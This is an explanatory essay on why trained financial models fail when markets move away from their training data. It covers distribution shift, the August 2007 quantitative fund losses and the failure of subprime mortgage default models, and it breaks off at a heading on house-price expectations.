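# Why trained models fail in financial markets unlike their training data

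## Trained models, market regimes and the ways new data can differ

Banks, lenders and investment funds use learned models to price securities, pick stocks and estimate which borrowers will default. A learned model is a rule for prediction or action. An analyst chooses its general form, and a computer adjusts its parameters to fit past data. Some of these models worked for years, then lost money quickly once the market stopped resembling that data. Well-known episodes include the losses of quantitative equity funds in August 2007, the mortgage defaults of 2007–2008 and the pandemic of 2020.

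Unfamiliar conditions are only one possible cause of such losses. A model may have fitted chance patterns in its data that never reflected how the market worked. Many investors may hold similar positions, which is called crowding, so that when one sells, the rest lose money. A fund may have borrowed so heavily that a modest loss forces it to sell, or its managers may have overridden a sound model. Separating these causes requires knowing what fitting a model to past data does and does not achieve.

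### Fitting a model to the past

Suppose a fund wants to predict next month's return on a stock, *y*, from facts it knows today, *x*, such as the stock's price relative to its earnings. Each past month supplies a pair (*x*, *y*). A candidate rule *f* turns *x* into a prediction *f*(*x*), and the squared error (*f*(*x*) − *y*)² measures the miss. Fitting means searching a family of rules for the one with the smallest average error over the *n* past pairs:

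(1/*n*) Σ (*f*(*xᵢ*) − *yᵢ*)²

This procedure is called empirical risk minimisation, one of two principles of learning that Vapnik set out in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*. "Empirical risk" is the average error on the sample. The fund cares about "true risk", the expected error on cases it has yet to meet. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey by Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), explains how the two are linked. If the old and new pairs are independent draws from the same probability distribution, empirical risk approaches true risk as the sample grows, and the rule that did best on the past will do nearly best on the future. Without a shared distribution, the argument no longer holds. A low average error on the training distribution, meaning the range and frequency of situations in the data behind the model, does not limit how large the error can be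 on a different distribution.

A larger sample does not fix this. Classical learning theory, as Zhao (2026) describes it in *From Approximation to Emergence*, concerns how large a sample must be before the fitted rule comes close to the best available predictor for the distribution that produced the sample. Another decade of data from calm markets only improves the estimate of how calm markets behave.

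Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025) formalize this problem for markets in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*. In their setup, each period has its own joint distribution of predictors and returns. The analyst fits a model to some or all earlier periods and judges it by its error in the current period, whose data were not used to fit it. The standard theory applies if these distributions are all the same, but if they differ, old observations can bias the model.

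Averaging creates a further weakness because it weights each situation by how often it occurred, and the situations that ruin investors are rare. Raman, Mishra and colleagues at JPMorgan (2026) note in *Toward Structured Financial Foundation Models* that defaults, liquidity shocks and market dislocations contribute little to average measures of fit, although they can dominate financial value and risk. A model can therefore perform poorly in a crash and still score very well on the measure used to select it.

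### Covariate shift, concept shift and regimes

A situation is out-of-distribution if it appears rarely or never in the training distribution. New data can differ from old data in two basic ways.

In covariate shift, the inputs take unfamiliar values while the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. For example, a model of stock returns might use the VIX, an index of the US stock market volatility implied by option prices. If the VIX never rose above 30 in the training data and now stands at 60, the input is new to the model, even if volatility still affects returns in the same way.

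In concept shift, the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, even if the inputs look ordinary. For example, a model may have learned that the past year's best-performing stocks tend to keep outperforming. After a market bottom, the reverse may hold for a while, as the worst-hit stocks rebound hardest. The stocks' past-year returns are still of a familiar size, but the model's predictions now have the wrong sign.

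Definitions of concept shift vary slightly. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) applies the term only when the distribution of the inputs stays the same. Tamang and colleagues apply it to any change in the relation between inputs and outputs, even if the distribution of the inputs also changes. The wider definition suits markets better, since a crisis can change both at once.

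Lenders have a practical reason to tell the two apart, because the remedy depends on which has occurred. When a bank's credit score no longer separates good borrowers from bad as well as it did, the bank may be attracting a different mix of applicants, each of whom defaults about as often as the model predicts, or the same kind of applicant may have become more likely to default. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) proposes a sequence of tests for this case. They estimate how much of the deterioration a changed mix of borrowers and a covariate shift can explain, and attribute the rest to decay in the model itself. Under covariate shift, an analyst can give more weight to old observations that resemble the new population, if there are any. Reweighting cannot recover a new relationship between borrowers' characteristics and default, because the old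 data do not contain it.

The distinction between covariate shift and concept shift also matters for monitoring. *Predicting Market Troughs* (2025) compares the distributions of a market model's five most important inputs in the training period and a later test period, and finds no significant covariate shift. This check is sensible and easy to run, because inputs can be observed immediately, but it cannot rule out concept shift, which can be detected only from outcomes.

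Market practitioners more often talk about regimes, which are stretches of time in which a market's averages, volatility and correlations stay roughly stable. *Regime Discovery and Intra-Regime Return Dynamics in Global Equity Markets* (2026) summarises the usual picture, in which markets alternate between calm and stressed states. The analyst partly decides where one state ends and another begins. *RegimeFolio* (2025), a system for building portfolios, sorts days into low, medium and high volatility by comparing the VIX with its values over the past 252 trading days. The dividing lines averaged 17.8 and 23.1 for 2020–2024, but they move with the recent past, so a VIX of 20 can count as high after a quiet year and low after a turbulent one.

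A change of regime can produce either kind of shift. When a market moves from calm to stress, a model receives volatility readings it has seldom seen, which is covariate shift. If investors who used to buy after every fall now sell instead, that is concept shift too.

### A worked example

Let *x* be spread evenly between −1 and 1, and let the true relation be *y* = 0.5*x*, with no noise. A linear model fitted to this data recovers the relation exactly, so it makes no errors.

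Now the relation flips to *y* = −0.5*x*. The model still predicts 0.5*x*, so it misses by *x*, and its squared error is *x*², which averages 1/3 over the interval. Always predicting zero would miss by 0.5*x*, for an average squared error of 1/12, so the fitted model's average squared error is four times as large. This is pure concept shift, because the inputs have exactly the distribution they had in training, and inspecting them could not have given a warning.

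In the other case, the relation stays the same but the input changes. Suppose the true response is 0.5*x* up to *x* = 1 and stays flat at 0.5 beyond that, and *x* reaches 4. The linear model extends its line and predicts 2. A decision tree divides the input range into intervals and predicts the average outcome in each, so at *x* = 4 it predicts the average from its last interval, which is close to 0.5 and almost exactly right.

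That result does not show that the tree is the better model. If the response had kept rising along the same line, its true value at *x* = 4 would have been 2, the linear model would have been exactly right and the tree would have missed by 1.5. The training data are the same in both cases. The model's form, which the analyst chose, determines how it extrapolates beyond *x* = 1, and the training data do not.

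| Situation | Linear model | Fine-grained decision tree | Always predicting zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 0 | about 0 | 1/12 |
| Relation flips, inputs unchanged | 1/3 | about 1/3 | 1/12 |
| *x* = 4, response flat at 0.5 | 2.25 | about 0 | 0.25 |
| *x* = 4, response still rising | 0 | about 2.25 | 4 |

*Squared error of three predictors. The first two rows are averages over all inputs.*

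Chen and Xia (2026) generalize this point in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*. Where the training distribution has zero probability, the relation between input and outcome is mathematically arbitrary, because any relation there fits the training distribution equally well. The usual measure of concept shift, the average gap between the old relation and the new one, therefore has no definite value once the new inputs leave the old range. At *x* = 4, it makes little sense to ask whether the relation has "changed", because the training data never determined it there. Chen and Xia instead compare the relation at each new point with the relation at nearby old points. This gives a number that can be estimated, though it measures a different quantity from the one in the older theory.

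Suppose the analyst wants more data and fits one line to equal amounts from before and after the flip. The best slope is then zero. Because the long history spans opposite regimes, the fitted line shows no relation, although a strong one held at every moment.

Suppose also that *y* is so noisy that *x* accounts for only 1% of its variance, a realistic strength for a monthly return forecast. Before the flip, the model's average squared error is 1% lower than that of always predicting zero. After the flip, it is 3% higher. The model is now harmful, but its error has risen by only about 4%, which a few unusually quiet months could hide. When a signal is weak, it therefore takes longer both to learn the original pattern and to detect that it has changed.

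### Why finance is harder than image recognition

In *Can Machines “Learn” Finance?*, Israel, Kelly and Moskowitz (2020), who all worked at the quantitative fund manager AQR Capital Management, compare return prediction with the fields where machine learning became well known. Those fields have much stronger signals and much more data. A person can pick out the cats in a thousand photographs with almost no mistakes, so the photographs contain plenty of signal for a model to learn. AlexNet, a famous image-recognition network, had about 61 million parameters and a vast number of pictures to estimate them from.

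The signals are weak. Israel and colleagues regress US stock market returns from 1926 to 2018 on a standard measure of how expensive the market is, its price divided by a long average of past earnings. This measure explains 0.5% of the variation in one-month returns and 29.6% of the variation in five-year returns, but the sample contains 1,115 separate months and only 19 separate five-year periods. An analyst who uses a longer horizon to get a stronger signal therefore has fewer separate observations to estimate it from.

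Researchers disagree about how weak the signals are, and Bryan Kelly has co-written papers on both sides. The 2020 article attributes the weakness largely to competition, which removes easy predictability. Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, accept that the best models explain only 1–2% of monthly variation in new data, but argue that at least 20% of the variation in market returns is predictable in principle. They reason that a model with many parameters and few observations inevitably absorbs noise, and that the minimum damage this does can be calculated from the predictors alone. If that minimum is *L*, true predictability must be at least (*R*² + *L*)/(1 + *L*), where *R*² is the share of variation that the model explained in new data. A model that explained nothing, with *L* at 0.25, would imply true predictability of at least 20%. The 20% figure needs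 some caution because the main theorem treats the noise as independent and identically distributed, which fits stock returns poorly, since their volatile months come in clusters. The dispute changes little for a fund deciding what to trade today, because it can't profit from predictability that no one can extract from the available history.

Markets have only one history, and sixty years of it provides 720 monthly observations. The standard chronology from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), *US Business Cycle Expansions and Contractions*, lists eight recessions since the end of 1966. They lasted 85 months in total, ranging from two months in 2020 to 18 months in 2007–2009. For a model meant to learn how markets behave in a recession, the effective sample size is closer to eight than to 720, and the eight recessions had quite different causes. A model also could not have used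 these dates in real time. *Business Cycle Dating* explains that NBER's dating committee sets them in retrospect and tends to identify a peak only some months after it has passed.

Thousands of stocks trade at once, but they provide less independent data than their number suggests because they tend to move together. Israel and colleagues find an average pairwise correlation of 71% among 100 standard portfolios of US stocks. Three common patterns of movement account for at least 80% of the portfolios' joint variation between 1927 and 2019, and in many shorter periods one pattern is enough. Adding predictors, such as satellite images or news text, does not help, because the number of observed returns limits how many parameters the data can support. Investors have to wait for more monthly returns, whereas a carmaker can collect more data for a self-driving system by sending the car out for another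 100,000 miles.

If the market changed during the 720 months of existing data, some of those months are unusable. A long training window includes outdated regimes, but a short one leaves too little data to estimate anything complicated. Capponi and colleagues tested windows of several fixed lengths on 17 US industry portfolios. In the recession that began in 1990, models with medium and long windows predicted worse than a constant forecast of zero, and the model with the shortest window explained only 0.9% of the variation. In the 2001 recession, the best model with a long window explained 11.7%. No single length was right for both recessions, and an investor in 1990 could not have known which kind had arrived.

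Finally, trading on a pattern can weaken it. A trader who predicts that a price will rise buys, and the buying pushes the price up until little of the predicted gain remains. As more traders learn the pattern, prices correct faster and the relation in the old data fades, as researchers have measured for published trading rules. Israel and colleagues contrast this with image recognition, where cats do not change because a program has learned to recognise them. Similarly, Raman and colleagues point out that credit limits and controls in lending alter later outcomes, so past data reflect the lender's old rules as well as borrowers' behaviour, and that borrowers may adapt when the rules change.

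These difficulties are worst for models that predict returns. They affect models of risk and execution less, because volatility is much more predictable than returns and records of trading costs cover hundreds of millions of transactions.

### Funds, factors, backtests and the Sharpe ratio

A quantitative fund chooses its trades mainly with statistical or learned models. Typically one part of the system gathers data, another forecasts returns and risks, and a third turns the forecasts into a portfolio. People still design the models and decide how much to borrow, and they can switch the system off.

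Many of these models rank stocks by factors, shared traits that seem to go with higher or lower returns. Value means a low price relative to a company's accounts, and momentum means recent gains. The best-known academic version of the value factor buys the 30% of stocks with the highest ratio of book value to market price and sells short the 30% with the lowest. (To sell short is to sell borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less.) Holding both sides cancels much of the market's overall movement, so the result depends mainly on the difference in returns between cheap and expensive stocks. If that difference changes sign, the fund loses money because a relation that held in the training data has reversed, much as it did for the linear model after the flip.

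Before risking money, a fund runs a backtest, a simulation of how a strategy would have done on past data. The result is usually summarized by the Sharpe ratio, the average yearly return above cash divided by the yearly volatility of returns. Israel and colleagues estimate that a typical single stock returns about 5% a year above cash with volatility of nearly 40%, a Sharpe ratio of about 0.13. The ratio for the market as a whole is a little over 0.25. They also report much higher ratios for learned strategies tested on historical data that was not used to fit them. A portfolio that bought the top tenth of stocks and sold the bottom tenth, ranked by a neural network with six factors, had a ratio of 1.53. A portfolio built the same way with six conventional factors had a ratio of −0.53.

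Israel and colleagues warn that a similar comparison left out trading costs, and that the extra predictability from sophisticated models tends to come from the stocks that cost most to trade. Chance also affects such comparisons. The standard error of a Sharpe ratio is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of years, so a strategy whose true ratio is 0.5 needs about 16 years of returns to be two standard errors above zero, and few regimes last that long.

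A disappointing result after a good backtest may also be due to overfitting, where the model fitted accidents of its training data and the pattern was never real. *Cross-Sectional Heterogeneity in LSTM Networks for Financial Time Series* (2026) describes the conditions that make this likely, which are very noisy daily returns and hundreds of candidate predictors with a small effective sample. An analyst who tries 200 worthless predictors at the usual 5% threshold should expect about ten to pass. An overfitted model fails on any fresh data, including months from its own training period that the analyst held back. In an out-of-distribution failure, the model passes that test and fails only when conditions change. The two are easy to confuse after a loss. *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization* (2026) observes that people invoke "out-of-distribution" to explain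 good performance as well as bad. The term explains a loss only when someone can specify which inputs or which relation changed, and show that the pattern held beforehand in data the analyst had not used to find it.

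## August 2007: quantitative equity funds lose money together

In a few days in early August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable quantitative funds in the United States lost between 5% and 30% of their value. Most of them ran market-neutral portfolios, buying and short-selling equal amounts of stock so that market-wide moves would roughly cancel out. They held mainly ordinary listed shares, whereas the trouble in finance that summer was in subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit. Mortgage losses had already caused two Bear Stearns credit funds to collapse in June, and the hedge fund firm Sowood Capital had lost more than 50% in July.

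### Five days

On Monday 6 August the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, rose 2.4%. It rose another 0.6% on Tuesday and 1.4% on Wednesday, and bonds, currencies and commodities had no unusual moves. On those two days model-driven stock funds lost heavily, while no other kind of hedge fund reported major losses. On Thursday the S&P 500 fell 2.95%, and the market-neutral funds, which were supposed to be unaffected by such a fall, kept losing money. On Friday the index barely moved, but the price changes that had hurt the funds all week largely reversed.

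*What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) collects the losses that newspapers reported at the time. Renaissance Technologies told investors that a key fund had lost 8.7% so far that month. Highbridge's Statistical Opportunities Fund was down 18% by the 8th, and Tykhe Capital's largest fund was down about 20%. Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities fund (GEO) lost more than 30% in a week. One of AQR's stock selection funds was down 21% for the year, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Another Hedge Fund Reports Trouble* (2007). These figures cover different periods, so they can't be used to rank the funds. On 13 August, Goldman Sachs (2007) announced that it and outside investors would put $3 billion into GEO, which was then worth about $3.6 billion.

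### A simulated fund

Hedge funds do not publish their trades. Khandani and Lo, both then at MIT, therefore simulated a simple strategy on public prices and used it as a measuring instrument. Each day it buys the stocks that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better. With *N* stocks, the position in stock *i* on day *t* is

*wᵢₜ* = −(1/*N*) (*Rᵢₜ₋₁* − *Rₘₜ₋₁*)

where *Rᵢₜ₋₁* is the stock's return on the previous day and *Rₘₜ₋₁* is the average return of all *N* stocks on that day. The further a stock fell behind the average, the more of it the strategy buys. The positions sum to zero, so the long side and the short side are equal in dollars.

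The strategy buys stocks that hurried sellers have pushed below their usual price and makes money when the prices recover. It loses money when yesterday's losers keep falling, as happens when a large seller needs several days to finish. A sharp loss is therefore a sign that somebody is liquidating.

Suppose the strategy holds $100 of stock long and $100 short, and gains $2 in a day. Under the standard US margin rule an investor needs $100 of capital for this, a leverage of 2:1, and has earned 2%. A fund that can support the same positions with $25 has leverage of 8:1 and has earned 8%. Losses grow in the same proportion. Khandani and Lo ran the strategy on more than 3,600 US stocks, with these results:

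| August 2007 | S&P 500 | Strategy at 2:1 | Strategy at 8:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +2.42% | +0.50% | +2.01% |
| Tuesday 7 | +0.62% | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | +1.44% | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.95% | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +0.04% | +5.92% | +23.67% |

Over the whole week the strategy lost 0.43% at 2:1 leverage, which is not unusual. The losses were worst in the stocks of small and mid-sized companies. Over the three bad days the strategy lost 9.33% in the fourth-smallest tenth of companies but made money in the smallest tenth. This pattern is consistent with a liquidation by large funds, because the smallest stocks are too thinly traded for them and the largest offer this strategy little profit.

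### Shrinking profits and growing leverage

Khandani and Lo assume leverage of 8:1, based on the strategy's own history. In 1995 the strategy earned an average of 1.38% a day before trading costs, though nobody could have earned that in practice because it required trading thousands of stocks daily. The average fell to 0.57% by 1998, 0.15% by 2006, and 0.13% in the first eight months of 2007, as more money was invested in trading the same small reversals, trading became cheaper and faster, and the market grew calmer.

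A manager whose investors still expected the returns of 1998 could borrow to make up the difference. The leverage needed in year *t* is

*θₜ* = 2 × (average daily return in 1998) / (average daily return in year *t*)

which gives nearly 8:1 for 2006 and nearly 9:1 for 2007. Real funds were in this region. *Goldman Sachs acts to support troubled fund*, a report in the trade publication Risk.net, puts GEO's leverage at six times before the rescue and 3.5 times after it. New capital lowers that ratio without any need to sell shares into a falling market.

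### When the selling began

Daily returns suggest that the trouble started on Tuesday. In a second paper with the same title, Khandani and Lo (2008) examined records of about 805 million trades from July to September 2007 and found earlier signs of it.

They reasoned that if funds were closing portfolios built on well-known factors, the stocks ranked highest and lowest on those factors should be trading unusually heavily. So they ranked the stocks in the S&P 1500 on three measures of cheapness and two of momentum, and measured how much of each day's variation in trading volume across stocks the rankings explained. The share had never stayed above 5% before July, but it began to climb in late July and passed 10% in early August. Portfolios that bought cheap stocks and shorted expensive ones had also been losing money since the start of July.

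Khandani and Lo used five-minute returns to date the liquidation more precisely. They identify a short burst on Wednesday 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30am, and a longer one on Monday 6 August, from the market open until about 1pm. Both are visible in the returns of portfolios sorted by factor, but not in the index. A version of the buy-the-losers strategy that trades every five minutes had earned an average of about 0.04% to 0.07% per trade in late July. It lost money on average on Monday 6 August, and its average loss on Wednesday 8 August was 0.19%.

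Khandani and Lo suspect that Wednesday was so much worse because buyers withdrew. By 2007 hedge funds did much of the work of official market-makers, the dealers who stand ready to buy when others want to sell, but unlike those dealers they had no obligation to stay in the market. Trading had already become more expensive, with the estimated effect of a trade on the price 1.5 times as large on 26 July as on 2 July. In the logarithmic formula they fitted, a $5,000 trade on 26 July moved the price as far as a $353,000 trade had on 2 July. That comparison depends heavily on the logarithm, but it is clear enough that trades were moving prices more.

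### How one sale could spread

Khandani and Lo's explanation, the unwind hypothesis, starts outside the stock market. They suggest that a firm with several kinds of investment lost heavily on mortgage-related credit in July and discovered the full loss when it valued its holdings after the end of the month. The firm needed cash or wanted less risk, and it sold its stock portfolio because mortgage securities are hard to sell in a panic.

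When a fund closes a market-neutral portfolio, it sells the stocks it holds and buys back the ones it has shorted, which pushes the first group down and the second up. This barely moves an index of the whole market, but any other fund with the same positions loses on both sides at once. Many funds had the same positions because they had applied similar methods to the same price history and found the same factors, and many used the same commercial software to control risk.

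The other funds then reach their own loss limits, or their lenders', and have to cut their positions by an amount that depends on their leverage. If the fund with $25 of capital, $100 of long positions and $100 of short ones loses $2.50, its remaining $22.50 supports only $180 of positions at 8:1, so it must close $20 of positions, eight times what it lost. A fund at 2:1 with the same positions and loss would have to close only $5. Each round of trading pushes prices further against everyone still holding the positions and brings more funds to their limits.

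The process stops when the sellers have finished or when outsiders with spare capital notice that stocks are mispriced. Either could explain Friday's rebound. The rebound is also the best evidence for the hypothesis, because price moves caused by real news about the companies would have been unlikely to reverse. Goldman Sachs blamed "overlapping trades" along with rising volatility and correlations.

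The first seller remains unknown. Khandani and Lo had no access to any fund's records and call their account tentative. They can't tell whether the selling began because a lender demanded cash or because several managers reduced risk at the same moment, each unaware of how many others held the same stocks.

### What a backtest would have shown

The nearest precedent was August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its bonds and Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a heavily leveraged hedge fund, began to collapse. Funds that traded bonds went through the same spiral of losses, demands from lenders and forced sales. When Khandani and Lo tested their strategy on those weeks, it earned 0.96% on the day of the default and 1.04% on the day LTCM lost $550 million. An analyst who ran the same test would have concluded, correctly for that year, that a credit crisis did not hurt the strategy.

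By 2007 such strategies held much more money. In one hedge fund database, the average stock fund of this type grew from $62 million in January 1994 to $229 million in July 2007, and the total passed $160 billion. Leverage had also grown, and more firms held both credit and stock portfolios, so a loss in one could force a sale in the other. Backtests used older prices from a market in which these funds were too small to hurt one another. For three days in August, the relation between yesterday's return and today's changed sign, a brief concept shift. The amount of capital in similar portfolios had grown beyond any level in the training data, and the usual models did not include it as an input.

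Crowding also made the recent past look safer than it was. Funds that buy after falls and sell after rises dampen price swings. This lowers the measured volatility of their strategies, which seems to justify more borrowing.

### Twenty-five standard deviations

Goldman's chief financial officer, David Viniar, told the *Financial Times* that the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". The standard deviation, or sigma, measures the typical size of a daily move. In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated that if daily returns followed the normal distribution, or bell curve, a loss that large would occur on one day in about 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years. They compare it to winning a national lottery 21 or 22 times in a row.

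They also anticipate the defence that real returns have fat tails, meaning that extreme days are far more common than under the bell curve. They call this true but irrelevant, on the grounds that multiplying so small a probability by 10¹⁰⁰ would still leave the event practically impossible. But fat tails can make a much bigger difference than that. Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common fat-tailed choice, gives very different waiting times when scaled to the same volatility:

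| Loss of at least | Normal distribution | Fat-tailed distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 3 sigma | 3 years | 7 months |
| 5 sigma | 14,000 years | 2.5 years |
| 7 sigma | 3.1 billion years | 7 years |
| 25 sigma | 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years | 300 years |

*Average wait for one such day, at 250 trading days a year. The normal column follows Dowd and colleagues.*

A single 25-sigma day is therefore not necessarily absurd, but several in a row still are if each day is independent of the last. Even the fat-tailed distribution would produce two in a row only about once every 22 million years. To explain Viniar's remark, one has to drop the assumption of constant volatility as well as the bell curve.

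Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) treats a similar excuse, the "10 sigma" event that LTCM partners blamed in 1998, as a problem in Bayesian inference. When a ruler gives an impossible length, the measurement is evidence that the ruler is wrong. Suppose that before August someone had thought the normal distribution a million times more likely than the fat-tailed one in the table. After a single 25-sigma day, they should have put the odds against the normal distribution at more than 10¹²⁶ to one.

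The number of sigmas also depends on the period used to calculate the standard deviation. Khandani and Lo's simulated strategy lost 6.85% in three days. That is a 7.6-sigma loss using the strategy's volatility in 2006, a calm year. Using its volatility in 2000, which was more than three times as high, the loss is about 2.4 sigma, which is large but not extraordinary. Price moves of this size had therefore happened before, but the historical data did not show how they would affect a crowd of funds that had set their leverage based on calm years.

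### Did the models fail?

Khandani and Lo first argue that no particular algorithm broke down. They imagine a popular strategy that buys every stock with an odd identification number and shorts every stock with an even one. If a big fund closes such a portfolio quickly, everybody else who holds it loses money, whether or not the numbers predict returns. Clifford Asness, AQR's founder, likewise blamed crowding and defended the models. Ten years later, in AQR's *The August of our Discontent* (2017), he recalled that the strategies had almost fully recovered within a few weeks.

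AQR sells such strategies and so has an interest in defending them, but the rebound in the simulated returns independently supports its defence, at least for short-term reversals. The defence is weaker for value strategies, because portfolios of cheap stocks had been falling since July, and Khandani and Lo accept that such a decline can simply mean investors have changed their minds about what those companies are worth.

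The opposing view concerns the other half of a quantitative fund's system, which forecasts risk. Matthew Rothman, an analyst at Lehman Brothers, wrote that risk models had understated the danger that week because nobody had calibrated them for quantitative managers "creating our own contagion". Khandani and Lo come close to agreeing. They say that quantitative models may have failed by treating risk as coming from outside a fund, when the funds' own size and similarity had become a source of it.

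The second view is more persuasive, because a correct forecast of returns did little to help a fund that could not hold its positions until the forecast came true. A fund that began Tuesday with $100 and ran the simulated strategy at 8:1 leverage had about $75 on Thursday evening. It ended Friday with about $93 if it kept its positions, $84 if it halved them on Thursday night, and $75 if it closed them. The return forecast was the same in all three cases. Whether a fund could keep its positions depended on its leverage, which people had chosen with the help of a risk model.

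It is harder to settle whether managers should have foreseen the losses. Goldman conceded in a report, reprinted in part in The New York Times' *The Quants Explain Disaster* (2007), that too many managers had used the same factors, but maintained that nobody could have forecast the scale of the selling. It proposed to rely more on its own factors. An anonymous hedge fund manager replied in the same article that prominent investors had warned about leverage and crowded trades for years, and that every rival would now be looking for unique factors too.

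No fund could see the others' positions, but all could see that the industry was growing and its profits were declining. Even a manager who recognized the danger had a reason not to cut leverage, because a fund that did so alone would report lower returns than its competitors for as long as markets stayed calm. Khandani and Lo point out that if all the funds had agreed to cut leverage together, each would have gained by breaking the agreement.

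## Housing models: mortgage defaults in 2007–2008 and Zillow in 2021

The mortgage losses that may have set off the selling of August 2007 were a surprise partly because models had failed there too. Lenders, rating agencies and investors had used models to estimate how many subprime borrowers would default, and far more did. The estimates were wrong because lenders had changed whom they lent to, and because analysts thought a national fall in house prices very unlikely. In 2021 the property website Zillow lost hundreds of millions of dollars using a different housing model to decide what to pay for homes it meant to resell. It overpaid while house prices were still rising.

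### A default model fitted to 1997–2000

A lender can keep a mortgage and collect the payments, or sell it. In securitisation, a bank pools thousands of loans and sells investors claims on the payments. The investors never meet the borrowers, so they judge the loans by a few recorded variables, mainly the FICO score, which summarises a borrower's history of repaying debts, and the loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan as a share of the home's value.

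The share of new subprime loans that were securitised rose from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) tested whether a default model from the start of that period still worked at the end. Their data covered securitised subprime loans for home purchases, of which 24,000 were issued in 1997 and 794,000 in 2005. They fitted a logistic regression to 267,511 loans from 1997–2000 to estimate the probability of default from the credit score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate, the type of loan, and whether the borrower had documented income and assets. They then kept the coefficients fixed and predicted how many later loans would default within two years.

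| Year of loan | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Share of defaults missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 25% |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 33% |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 42% |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 56% |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 70% |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 77% |

*Calculated from the actual rates and average errors in Rajan and colleagues.*

The model predicted fewer defaults on loans made in 2006 than on loans made in 2001, but the actual default rate doubled. Average credit scores had risen from 611 to 636 between those years, which made the later borrowers look safer by the standards of 1997–2000.

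The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and small deposits. Among 2006 loans, the error was about a third smaller for borrowers whose scores were 70 points higher. When Rajan and colleagues refitted the model each year on all earlier loans, it still underestimated the default rate on 2006 loans by 20.1 percentage points for borrowers with incomplete documents and by 9.8 points for those with full documents. For 2001 and 2002 loans, the errors were similar for both groups.

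To check that the model had worked in the early period, they repeated the exercise within that period, using loans with incomplete documents. A model fitted to 1997–1998 missed the default rate on 1999 loans by 0.9 percentage points, and one fitted to 1997–1999 missed the rate on 2000 loans by 1.0 percentage point. Neither error differs significantly from zero. An overfitted model would have failed this test, so overfitting does not explain the later errors.

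### Why the same score came to mean a riskier loan

Rajan and colleagues distinguish hard information, such as a credit score, from soft information, which an outsider cannot verify. A loan officer may learn in an interview that the borrower's job is insecure, or suspect that an appraiser has inflated the value of the home. Collecting soft information takes time, and a lender benefits from it only if it will bear the loss from a default. Investors who buy the loan price it using the recorded variables, so a lender that plans to sell earns nothing from the interview to offset its cost.

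Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score. Eighty have secure jobs, and 5% of them will default. The other 20 are likely to lose their jobs, and half of them will default. A lender that keeps its loans interviews everyone and turns the 20 away, so 5% of its loans default. A lender that sells its loans skips the interviews and lends to all 100, and 14 default. A model fitted to the first lender's loans predicts 5% for this score and underestimates the second lender's default rate by nine percentage points. This is concept shift, although no applicant has become riskier and the credit bureau calculates the score as before.

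Interest rates give indirect evidence of the missing interviews. When a lender knows its borrowers, it charges different rates to people with the same credit score. The credit score and the loan-to-value ratio together explained 3% of the variation in interest rates on new loans in 1997, and 50% by 2006.

One rival explanation is that securitisation made funding cheaper, so lenders could accept riskier borrowers. Rajan and colleagues answer that riskier borrowers should then have paid more, which would have widened the spread of interest rates at any given credit score. The spread narrowed instead, and it narrowed fastest at low scores, where soft information matters most. In the published version, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) describe a more deliberate process, in which lenders had an incentive to make loans that looked good on the reported variables even when unreported ones pointed to a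 weak borrower.

### The Lucas critique

Rajan and colleagues present their result as a case of the Lucas critique. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that statistical relations estimated under one economic policy may not hold under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. In the mortgage market, the change came from investors who were willing to buy loans based on a score.

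A longer history would not have helped here either, because it would have mixed two kinds of lending. The critique also creates a problem for regulators, because under Basel II the capital a bank must hold depends partly on modelled probabilities of default. Any rule that rewards a good score gives lenders a reason to find borrowers who score well but show few other signs that they will repay.

Researchers still dispute how much of the damage securitisation caused. *Securitization and Mortgage Default* finds that prime adjustable-rate loans, made to borrowers with good credit, became delinquent at a 30% higher rate if lenders had sold them into private securities. Securitised subprime loans defaulted less than other subprime loans, but only because the worst loans failed before anyone could sell them. *Agency Conflicts in Residential Mortgage Securitization* (2017) suggests that the cause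 may have been visibly riskier lending rather than securitisation itself.

Kiefer and Mayock (2020) raise a broader objection in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* They fitted default models to the loans of each year from 2004 to 2016 and used each model to predict defaults in all the other years. A model fitted to home-purchase loans from 2006 underpredicted defaults on 2007 loans by 37%. One fitted to 2007 loans overpredicted defaults on 2015 loans by 363%. A more flexible model did not solve the problem, as a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines the votes of many decision trees, usually did worse than logistic regression. Models also failed when both the training and test loans dated from after 2008, by which time private securitisation had almost disappeared.

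Kiefer and Mayock argue that job losses and falling home values trigger defaults, and that the link between those events and the variables lenders use varies from year to year. Among 2007 buyers, those who had borrowed the full price of the home were about 18 percentage points more likely to default than those who had borrowed less than 60% of it. Among 2016 buyers, the difference was 0.9 points.

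These results show that a default model can fail without a boom in securitisation, but they do not show that securitisation did no harm before 2007. They also fit the Lucas critique in its general form, since lenders became much stricter after the crisis. When Kiefer and Mayock gave the 2006 model the actual later path of house prices, unemployment and mortgage rates, its shortfall for 2007 purchase loans shrank from 37% to 12%, which suggests that the economy caused much of the shortfall.

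### What analysts expected of house prices

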